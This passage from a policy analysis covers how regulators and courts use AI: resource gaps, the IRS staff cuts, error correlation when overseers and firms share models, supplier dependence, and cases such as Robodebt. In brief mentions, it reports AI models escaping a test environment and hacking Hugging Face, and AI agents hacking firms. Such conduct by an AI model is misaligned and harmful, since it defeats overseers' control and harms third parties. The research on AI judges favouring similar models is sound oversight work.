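The opposing view is that a judge's reasons are part of the judgment. The losing side can use them to find an error and appeal, and everyone else can learn from them what the law requires. Writing them also tests the decision, because a judge who can't justify the expected result may change it. That check is lost if the judge picks the winner and a language model then writes the reasons, since the model can produce a plausible justification for either side.

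Defenders of automation can reply that human judges also rationalise, that their clerks already draft many judgments, and that Frauke reuses passages that judges wrote. This is a good answer for flight-delay claims, where judges have settled the law and the reasons barely differ, provided that the loser can easily get a hearing before a judge. It is much weaker when a court has to interpret a new rule, decide whether a witness is lying or punish a firm. In those cases the judge should work out the reasons before seeing a machine's draft.

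The EU's AI Act allows software to assist judges but says that a human must make the final decision. A judge's signature on a software-written draft doesn't guarantee this. If judges change only 2% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent, or the judges may have stopped reading them. A court could find out by planting errors in a random sample of drafts and counting how many its judges catch before any judgment goes out.

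## Unequal money, staff, data and computing power

Regulators may have less money than the firms they oversee. Large firms can pay more for engineers and computing power, and they already hold the data that an overseer has to ask for. But a regulator can also face a poorer opponent in court, where a defendant who can't afford an accountant is at a disadvantage.

### Where authorities lag behind firms

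The broadest comparison comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and regulators. It found that 48% of the authorities were only exploring AI or not engaged with it. The first two rows of the table come from this survey, and the third comes from other surveys that Fernández, Charnay and colleagues compare in an article for S&P Global.

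| | Financial firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced use of AI | 40% | 20% |
| Testing or using AI agents | 52% | 28% |
| Clear AI strategy | 42% | 18% |

The gap is smaller for established banks and insurers. In the Cambridge survey, 30% of traditional institutions reported advanced use of AI, compared with 47% of fintechs, which sell financial services built on new technology and made up more than half of the firms surveyed. Most of the common uses are also in the back office, such as automating paperwork and writing software, and a regulator can check a bank's lending without matching its AI for those tasks.

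A bank's supervisor needs to be able to judge the bank's AI. In a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. Only 24% of authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on how firms use AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Only 18% collect data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers. The market-wide monitoring that Mills proposed for the FCA couldn't work without that data. Only 5% track whether AI makes markets move together.

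In poorer countries, 10% of authorities report advanced use of AI, compared with 33% in advanced economies. But 36% of authorities in poorer countries expect AI to transform their work by 2030, compared with 17% in advanced economies. This is perhaps because they have fewer supervisors and hope to skip a generation of expensive software.

When asked what held them back, 48% of authorities named training, 47% talent, 46% data and 45% infrastructure. Some of the gap is deliberate. Fernández and colleagues point out that supervisors must be able to explain their decisions and defend them legally, which limits the models they can use.

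### Staff and pay

The European Commission's AI Office has one of the hardest recruiting tasks because it oversees the companies that pay AI specialists most. *Regulating AI Agents* compares base pay for senior technical staff.

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR, a private organisation that tests AI models | $200,000–$340,000 |
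| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000 |

Some company roles pay more than $724,000, and employees may also receive shares. The top of the AI Office's pay range is less than half the bottom of the companies' range. No public body can match the companies, but the British institute, which is also publicly funded, pays much more than the AI Office. The AI Office has to follow the Commission's rigid employment rules, which limit pay and slow hiring. It has still attracted some top researchers, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, so pay isn't decisive for everyone.

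The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but only some of them enforce rules. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). The Commission has named four dangers for the unit to cover: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. If the unit dealt only with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would have three people for each danger at each company.

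The AI Office's two main enforcement units have a total of 71 staff, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

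Thorough tests of a leading model also need a lot of computing power, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds no clear plan for how the AI Office will get it. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

A regulator's workload can also grow faster than the regulator can hire. The FCA is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses, such as law and accountancy firms, for compliance with money-laundering rules, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). It already regulates about 35,500 firms, so the total would rise to about 2.7 times its current level, although the FCA would check the new firms only on money laundering. It plans to use generative AI to sort the information that firms send it.

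### Models that overseers can't test

A bank and its regulator can buy the same public AI models, so most overseers have models about as good as those of the firms they oversee. The gap is much larger for those who oversee AI developers. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these private models have been hard to control in internal tests.

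Developers also limit some models to selected users. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations, and The Next Web reports that the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to Mythos. That was before August 2026, when the office gained the power to demand access. The AI Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer might argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model kept for internal use.

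Overseers may also learn of accidents late. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

### The IRS after its staff cuts

The IRS, the US tax authority, is the nearest thing to a test of whether software can replace an overseer's staff. It lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and the Treasury secretary told Congress that an "AI boom" would make up for part of the loss, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026).

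Enforcement revenue fell by about 5%, or almost $5bn, in the 2025 fiscal year, and the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits than the year before, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* (2026). Treasury officials told Reuters that revenue then rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. A breakdown in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), based on a TIGTA report, shows that it would be premature to conclude that losing a quarter of its staff did the IRS little harm.

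| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1bn | $10.0bn | $6.5bn |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8bn | $82.1bn | $81.8bn |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1bn | $98.7bn | $93.8bn |

In 2025, 87% of the money came from people whose debts the IRS already knew about. In February 2024, the IRS had restarted the automatic reminder letters it paused during the pandemic, and these brought in money with little staff time. This shows that software can do some of the work, but sending a reminder is much easier than finding hidden income. Revenue from audits, which look for hidden income, fell by 35%.

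The remaining staff also look more productive than they actually were. Dividing a full year's revenue by the number of employees left at the end of the year gives $4.9m per employee for the unit that collects debts by phone and letter, up 88% from $2.6m. Dividing by the average of the two year-end staff counts gives about $3.7m, up about 40%, and some of that increase came from the restarted letters.

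The figures are even harder to interpret because an audit can take years, so much of the revenue in 2025 and early 2026 came from work that began before the cuts. TIGTA expects the effects to become "more apparent over time", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* (2026). By January 2026 audit and collection staff had fallen further, to 17,517. The IRS expects to spend $5.1bn on enforcement in fiscal 2026, down from $7.2bn.

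The cuts were a poor test of AI because the IRS lost AI specialists too. GAO reports that the IRS's research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. Another team lost half its staff and paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects. One official told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model that picks returns for audit because the agency might have nobody to carry out the audits. The IRS spent little on AI even before the cuts. Its two main AI units spent just over $58m in fiscal 2024, less than 0.5% of the agency's regular annual budget of $12.3bn.

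The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, replacing some of those who had left (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). TIGTA now calls the headcount "consistent with historical staffing", but says the rapid cuts led many experienced employees to leave (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*). A new auditor can send letters within weeks but may need years to learn how a large partnership hides income.

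The IRS's chief executive told lawmakers that technology helps the agency target its audits more efficiently, according to NPR. He may be right, but revenue alone can't confirm it. The best measure would be the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The IRS put it at $696bn for 2022, with 77% coming from people who reported too little tax. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that the next estimate is late. It also cites a projection, which nobody can yet check, that the cuts will cost $600bn over ten years.

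### When the poorer side can keep up

An overseer doesn't have to match a firm's spending, because checking a piece of work is often cheaper than producing it. The cost of checking is

C = s × k × P

where P is what the firm spends on producing its filings, k is the cost of checking one filing as a share of the cost of producing it, and s is the share of filings the overseer checks. If k is 1/20, checking everything costs 1/20 of what the firm spends, and checking a random 10% costs 1/200. The table shows the cost of overseeing a firm that spends £20m a year on its filings.

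| Cost of checking a filing, relative to producing it | Check everything | Check a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | £1m | £100,000 |
| 1/2 | £10m | £1m |
| 2 | £40m | £4m |

Matching an invoice against the buyer's copy would belong in the top row. Tracing income through several layers of partnerships may belong in the bottom row, because the auditor has to reconstruct what the tax adviser knew from the start. AI can reduce the work of checking, but a firm can add to it by burying the important facts in thousands of pages.

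A 10% sample will usually miss a single bad case, but it is good for finding faults that recur. If a lender's software wrongly refuses 30 applicants, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and a checker who notices one can look for more.

### What falling AI prices change

Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If both sides spent money only on AI, their costs would fall equally and k would stay the same. But an overseer usually also needs people, and their pay doesn't fall.

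Suppose a firm spends £200 on AI to prepare a filing, and the overseer spends £10 to check it, £6 on AI and £4 on an official's time. A year later, the filing costs about £15 and the check about £4.50.

| | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost per filing | £200 | £15.38 |
| Overseer's cost per check | £10 | £4.46 |
| Checking as a share of producing | 5% | 29% |

If the number of filings stays the same, the overseer's costs fall by more than half. But if the firm keeps spending the same amount and makes 13 times as many filings, checking them all costs almost six times as much. Overseers therefore gain from cheaper AI mostly where they don't need an official on each case, or where the firm has no reason to file more.

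Random samples help here too, because their accuracy depends mainly on how many filings the overseer checks and hardly at all on how many exist. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen filings break the rules, the true share is probably between 1% and 3%, whether the firm made 10,000 filings or 130,000.

Deterrence is harder to preserve. With 1,000 checks, the chance that the overseer examines any particular filing falls from 10% to 0.8% as the number of filings rises from 10,000 to 130,000. The fine for each violation found would then have to be 13 times as large to deter equally well. The overseer could instead base the fine on the estimated total number of violations. If 2% of the sampled filings are unlawful, the firm has about 2,600 unlawful filings in total, and the overseer could fine it for 1,300 to give it the benefit of the doubt. The overseer would need a law that allows this, and the firm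 should be able to ask for a larger sample.

The price of a given level of AI ability falls over time, but the newest models can remain expensive. An overseer that accepts last year's ability pays about a thirteenth of last year's price. Last year's ability is probably enough to match records but may not be enough to spot a misleading report that a newer model wrote. Overseers that buy slowly also lose some of the benefit of falling prices. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved contracts, and the office that handles those contracts had just lost more than 40% of its staff.

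### Paying for overseers

If computing keeps getting cheaper, shortages of skilled staff and of access to firms' data and models will be harder to fix than a shortage of computing power. Levies on firms can pay for staff, and the FCA already funds itself from fees on the firms it regulates. If the AI Office had 160 supervisory staff at an average cost of $300,000 each, it would need $48m a year. Ten large developers could cover that with $4.8m each, roughly the base pay of 11 senior engineers at the top of the ordinary range.

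A levy reduces the overseer's dependence on the government's budget but could make it dependent on the industry. Legislators can limit this by setting the amount in advance and making payment compulsory, so that no firm can punish the overseer by withholding money. They would also have to loosen the AI Office's salary bands before it could use the extra money to offer higher pay.

Secondments reduce the pay problem. An engineer who moves from the bottom of the companies' pay range to the top of the AI Office's gives up $132,000 a year, which more people might accept for one year than for a career. If the company keeps paying the difference, the engineer has a reason to please it. The engineer may also return knowing how the overseer chooses its cases. Secondees should therefore not work on their employer's cases or see the signals that the overseer keeps secret. Independent experts can also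 help without joining the staff, as on the AI Office's 60-member scientific panel.

Shared tools suit authorities that can't afford their own. If 50 authorities split the £5m cost of building a tool equally, each pays £100,000. Authorities in poorer countries would gain most, but many would need new infrastructure first, since 46% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey use no cloud computing. They would also need to adapt the tool to their own laws, and a fault in it would affect every authority using it. Governments can share computing power too, as Britain does with its supercomputers.

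### Getting data, models and inside information

Giving regulators compulsory access probably achieves more for the money than giving them extra computing power, because good records make every later check cheaper. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and to fine developers up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m for refusing. Once the rules on high-risk AI systems take effect, national authorities will also be able to demand documents and data on those systems, and in some cases source code.

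These powers help only if authorities use them routinely. Lawfare reports that developers are watching whether the AI Office treats information requests as an ordinary tool or saves them for exceptional cases. A financial regulator can start with less effort by adding a question to its regular returns about which AI models each firm uses and who supplies them. Most authorities in the Cambridge survey don't yet collect this information. Access to a model itself takes more work, because someone has to run the tests and keep the model secure during them.

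Insiders can further reduce the cost of an investigation because they know which documents to ask for. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and EU law protects them from retaliation. Legal protection doesn't replace the income of someone who can no longer find work in the industry, so the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases where the penalties exceed $1m.

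Whether a reward is large enough depends on the size of the fine. Suppose an engineer earning $400,000 a year expects reporting a fault to cost five years' pay, or $2m, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the report will lead to a fine. With a reward of 10%, the fine would have to exceed $80m for the expected reward to outweigh the lost pay. Rewards therefore work best against large companies that face large fines, and are much weaker for employees of a small lender or a public agency, where the fine may be small or there may be none.

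An overseer doesn't pay insiders for their tips until it collects a fine, but from the start it has to pay staff to read them. It also has to separate true tips from those invented with AI, as newsrooms do, or the insiders who sent true ones will have taken the risk for nothing.

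## When overseer and overseen use the same AI models

Training a large AI model costs far more than most overseers can spend, so they build on the same commercial models as the firms they check. In the 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 76% of industry respondents and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. Since 24% of regulators used no foundation model, OpenAI supplied about 63% of those that used any. This concentration worries 43% of regulators and 28% of firms.

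Many AI products run on another company's model, so an overseer that buys from a different vendor may still share a model with the firms it checks. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that switching vendors may change nothing if both vendors rely on the same model.

Some overseers get their AI from a body they oversee. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, uses GPT@EC, a chat tool that the European Commission runs. The tool uses OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud and models from the French company Mistral, according to the supervisor's privacy notice (EDPS, 2026). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Commission and other EU bodies, has tested the same tool, according to the Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office*.

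When an overseer uses the same AI model as the firm it oversees, its AI may overlook the same violations as the firm's AI, and the model's supplier gains power over the overseer.

### Why a second check may catch little

Suppose a lender's AI checks its loan refusals for violations, and the regulator's AI then checks them again. Each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

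e² + r·e(1 − e)

where e is the miss rate of each system and r is the correlation between their misses. The e² is what chance alone would produce, and e(1 − e) is the most that the overlap can add. If r is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Correlation (r) | Violations that both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the lender's misses that the regulator catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
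| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The regulator could easily fail to notice the problem, because its system catches 90% of violations in an ordinary test, however strongly its misses correlate with those of the lender's AI. But if the lender corrects the violations its own AI finds, only the ones that AI missed remain, and with a correlation of 0.5 the regulator's system catches fewer than half of them.

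A less accurate reviewer can therefore catch more of the violations that the lender's AI misses. A reviewer who misses 30% of violations, but whose misses are unrelated to those of the lender's AI, would leave 3% of violations undetected, compared with 5.5% for the more accurate system whose misses are correlated with those of the lender's AI.

The formula also applies to false positives. Suppose two systems each wrongly flag 5% of lawful cases, and the overseer acts only when both flag a case. The false positive rate would fall to 0.25% if their errors were unrelated, but only to 2.6% if the correlation were 0.5.

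### How alike the models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Regulators and large firms both want the most accurate models, so a regulator's model may miss mistakes made by a firm's model.

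Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each employer had picked a quarter at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each used a randomly chosen language model to pick, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

An overseer also needs to know whether its model is lenient toward similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured similarity as

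similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When two systems have the same error rate, this simple version of the measure equals r, so a regulator can estimate r by running both systems on cases with known answers. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities the models gave each answer.

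All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

Later work confirms the bias but suggests it can be modest. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that a common measure of favouritism mostly reflected the quality of the answers. After correcting for this, they found that judges from four families of open models favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A larger fault was that the judges reversed more than half of their verdicts when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

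Researchers disagree about how to measure shared mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the result depends on which models are compared. If they all fail on the same questions, researchers using the method may attribute the failures to hard questions rather than to similarities between the models. The cause matters to a regulator deciding whether to add human reviewers, who could catch violations that AI models miss because of similar training but would also miss those that are hard for everyone to spot.

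These studies mostly used exam questions, and the correlation on real violations could be higher or lower.

### Counting independent decision-makers

When several systems have correlated errors, they contain less independent judgement than their number suggests. The number of independent forecasters that n equally good ones are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies helped little in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where their errors had a correlation of 0.77. By the same calculation, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

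Firms that use the same model may also act alike in markets. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models could converge on the same strategy without collaborating. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this with 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three sets of instructions and had the resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions. They then removed the part of each bid explained by visible features of the order, such as its size, and compared what was left.

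The unexplained parts of bids by two deployments of the same model had a correlation of +0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078). For two different models, the correlation was +0.0001. The effect ranged from −0.05 to +0.17 across developers and faded when the models' answers were set to be more random.

Different models make correlated forecasts but uncorrelated bids, probably because a forecast has a right answer that all good models approach and a bid does not. Buying models from different suppliers may therefore make firms' market behaviour more varied without making their factual checks much more independent.

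Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They tried this on one day of data from a cryptocurrency auction, where 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised the standard measure of concentration, the sum of squared market shares, from 0.066 to 0.228.

Firms that only share a model are much more independent of each other than identities that share an operator. With a correlation of 0.053, ten firms using the same model are equivalent to about seven independent firms under the formula for correlated forecasters. A regulator that counted the ten as one firm would therefore greatly exaggerate the concentration.

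### Prices, updates and lost access

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, according to its *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). Google and Anthropic made similar offers. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that such offers weaken the government's bargaining position, because staff build their work around a tool and then find it hard to switch.

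Under the next deal with OpenAI, US agencies get a 50% discount on their usage for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no minimum order, according to the government's purchasing agency, GSA. An inspectorate whose usage would normally cost $400,000 a year would pay $200,000, up from $1 under the previous deal. Competition between suppliers would limit future price increases, but British public bodies often buy AI without it. They have signed more than 280 AI contracts, worth over £500m, without a competitive process since Labour took office in 2024, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026).

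Suppliers can also change a model while an authority is using it. Suppose a regulator's system flags 2% of lenders' letters to customers as misleading, and after an update it flags 4%. The letters may have got worse, or the model may have become stricter. If the lenders draft their letters with the same model, both may have happened. To check whether the model has become stricter, the regulator can keep a fixed set of old letters, run them again after each update, and see whether the system flags more of them.

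The clearest case of lost access was caused by a government rather than a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute over military uses of its models. The Federal Housing Finance Agency dropped Claude at the same time as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies it regulates, according to Virginia Business' *US Treasury, federal housing agency ending use of Anthropic products* (2026). The Hill reported that thousands of health department staff had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. The department includes the Food and Drug Administration, which had spent a year training its reviewers to use Claude. One employee told NOTUS that for serious scientific work "there is no substitute", although ChatGPT and Gemini remained available.

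A court suspended the order in March, and GSA began restoring access on 3 April, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In August the judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, Huamani (2026) reported. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A week after the ruling, a Pentagon official said the department still designated the company a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

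A regulator's legal independence doesn't protect its access to its AI tools. A government that wanted to weaken it could take those tools away without changing the regulator's powers or dismissing anyone.

### Authorities that investigate their suppliers

Before its power to demand access to AI models took effect, the European Commission relied on developers to offer access. In May 2026 it welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5 (Agence Europe, *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5*, 2026). Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, Agence Europe reported.

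The Commission is now examining OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, while its own chat tool runs partly on OpenAI's models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

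The United States has a similar conflict. On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's discount for all federal agencies was due to begin the next day.

In none of these cases did a supplier cut off an authority that was investigating it. Doing so would look like an admission of guilt, and the company could lose its other public contracts. A more likely danger is that officials go easy on a company whose product their colleagues use every day. Investigators might also put confidential case files into the supplier's own model. To prevent that, nobody working on a case against an AI company should use its models for the case, even through another vendor's product.

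### Ways to reduce the dependence

A regulator can sometimes benefit from using the same model as a firm it oversees. If it has a lender's model and instructions, it can rerun a refused application and check whether the lender's account of the decision is accurate. A shared model also spreads development costs, and one repair fixes a fault for every user. But the regulator should avoid relying on that model to judge whether the refusal was lawful.

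Governments could regulate AI suppliers directly. British and EU law already lets financial authorities oversee technology companies that many banks depend on. No country yet applies such rules to the developer of a foundation model, although the criteria would fit, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that a Bank of England committee has identified concentration among AI suppliers as a possible risk to the financial system. The rules could require suppliers to give notice of changes and wait a minimum period before ending access, but supervising them would take scarce technical staff.

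Authorities can also buy from several suppliers. TechRadar reports that the European Parliament's AI platform combines ChatGPT and Claude with open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Having several suppliers protects an authority against a price rise, an outage or a ban, though staff have to test and secure each model.

A majority vote among several models does much less to correct mistakes that the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that most of the models shared.

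Using several models helps more if people review the cases on which the models disagree. If two models each err on 10% of files and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 9% of them. An authority with 100,000 files would have to read 9,000 by hand, and would still miss another 5,500 on which both models were wrong.

Open-weight models solve most of the supplier problem, because nobody can withdraw or alter the authority's copy. The authority can also rerun the same version years later if someone appeals. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for the EU's 24 official languages, built on Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B, according to Slator (2026). The Commission used public supercomputers for the project. But Mixtral dates from 2023, so a regulator might use it to translate documents but want a newer model to find a well-hidden violation.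 Running a model also takes hardware and engineers. Open models' mistakes are not much more varied, either. Among 349 of them, Kim and colleagues found that pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Independent evidence is a better remedy for shared mistakes than a second model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports tests of three AI judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. The material a judge could see mattered more than which judge was used. A regulator whose AI reads only a lender's summary would therefore probably gain more from adding customers' complaints and bank records than from buying another model. Simple matching software, such as a program that checks invoices against payments, also has different weaknesses from a language model. But these checks work only where someone other than the firm holds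 a record.

Human reviewers are another independent check, but they find few shared mistakes if they review cases at random. Suppose 2% of 100,000 filings break the rules, and two AI systems each miss 10% of the violations, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The two systems would miss the same 110 violations, among about 98,000 lawful filings. A team that reviewed a random 1,000 of the filings both systems cleared would find about one of the 110.

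The regulator can measure the overlap more cheaply by planting known violations in the filings. Of 200 planted violations, about two would get past both systems if their errors were unrelated, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. This tests only the kinds of violation that staff think to plant, so the regulator still needs some random reviews to find others.

The reviewers must also stay independent of the AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that human forecasters were still more accurate than the best language model, but warned that this advantage could shrink as they rely more on AI. Reviewers, like judges, should therefore reach their own conclusion before they see the system's. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes regular tests of whether staff can still overrule the AI, like pilots' proficiency checks. The tests would take time from casework, and staff who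 failed would need retraining on cases without AI.

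## Keeping AI-equipped overseers accountable

Staff who can still overrule the AI are one protection against a faulty overseer. For years, authorities in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands ran systems without enough such staff. The software was simple by today's standards, but the authorities treated suspicion as proof and so demanded money from many thousands of people who did not owe it.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

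Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds yearly totals from employers. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt system spread each person's total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between January and June, then loses the job, claims benefits from July to December and truthfully reports no income. The software assumes the student earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and a debt of A$5,850, although the student owes nothing.

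The government then asked the person to explain the difference and raised the debt if it received no further information. People therefore had to disprove unproven claims, often with payslips several years old. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763bn from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751m from 381,000 of them. The judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The New Daily (2023) reported that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

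The government agreed to refund the money and paid a A$112m settlement. In June 2026 a court approved another A$548.5m, and about 125,000 claimants will share A$475m of it, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4bn, over three times what it recovered.

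### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made the same arithmetic mistake between 2013 and 2015. Its system, MiDAS, spread the quarterly earnings that employers reported evenly over the weeks, and treated a mismatch with what claimants had reported as fraud. MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of four times the overpayment. A false overpayment of $1,000 could become a bill for $5,000, before interest.

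The state later reviewed 40,195 findings the software had made alone and found 85% of them wrong, as Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state settled for $20m.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials examined the high-risk cases by hand but weren't told why the model had scored them that way. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small fault, which made mistakes ruinous. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't document a €300 contribution might have to repay the full amount. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

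A Dutch court stopped another system, SyRI, before anyone had shown comparable harm. SyRI combined records on work, tax, housing, debts and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud, and the government used it in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Neither the court nor the people flagged could check how the model worked, and the law didn't require the government to tell people it had flagged them.

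### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to choose which welfare applications city staff should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which had access to the project, reported on it in 2025.

The city left out obvious features such as nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using the model. The first version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. To correct this, developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap nearly vanished in their tests.

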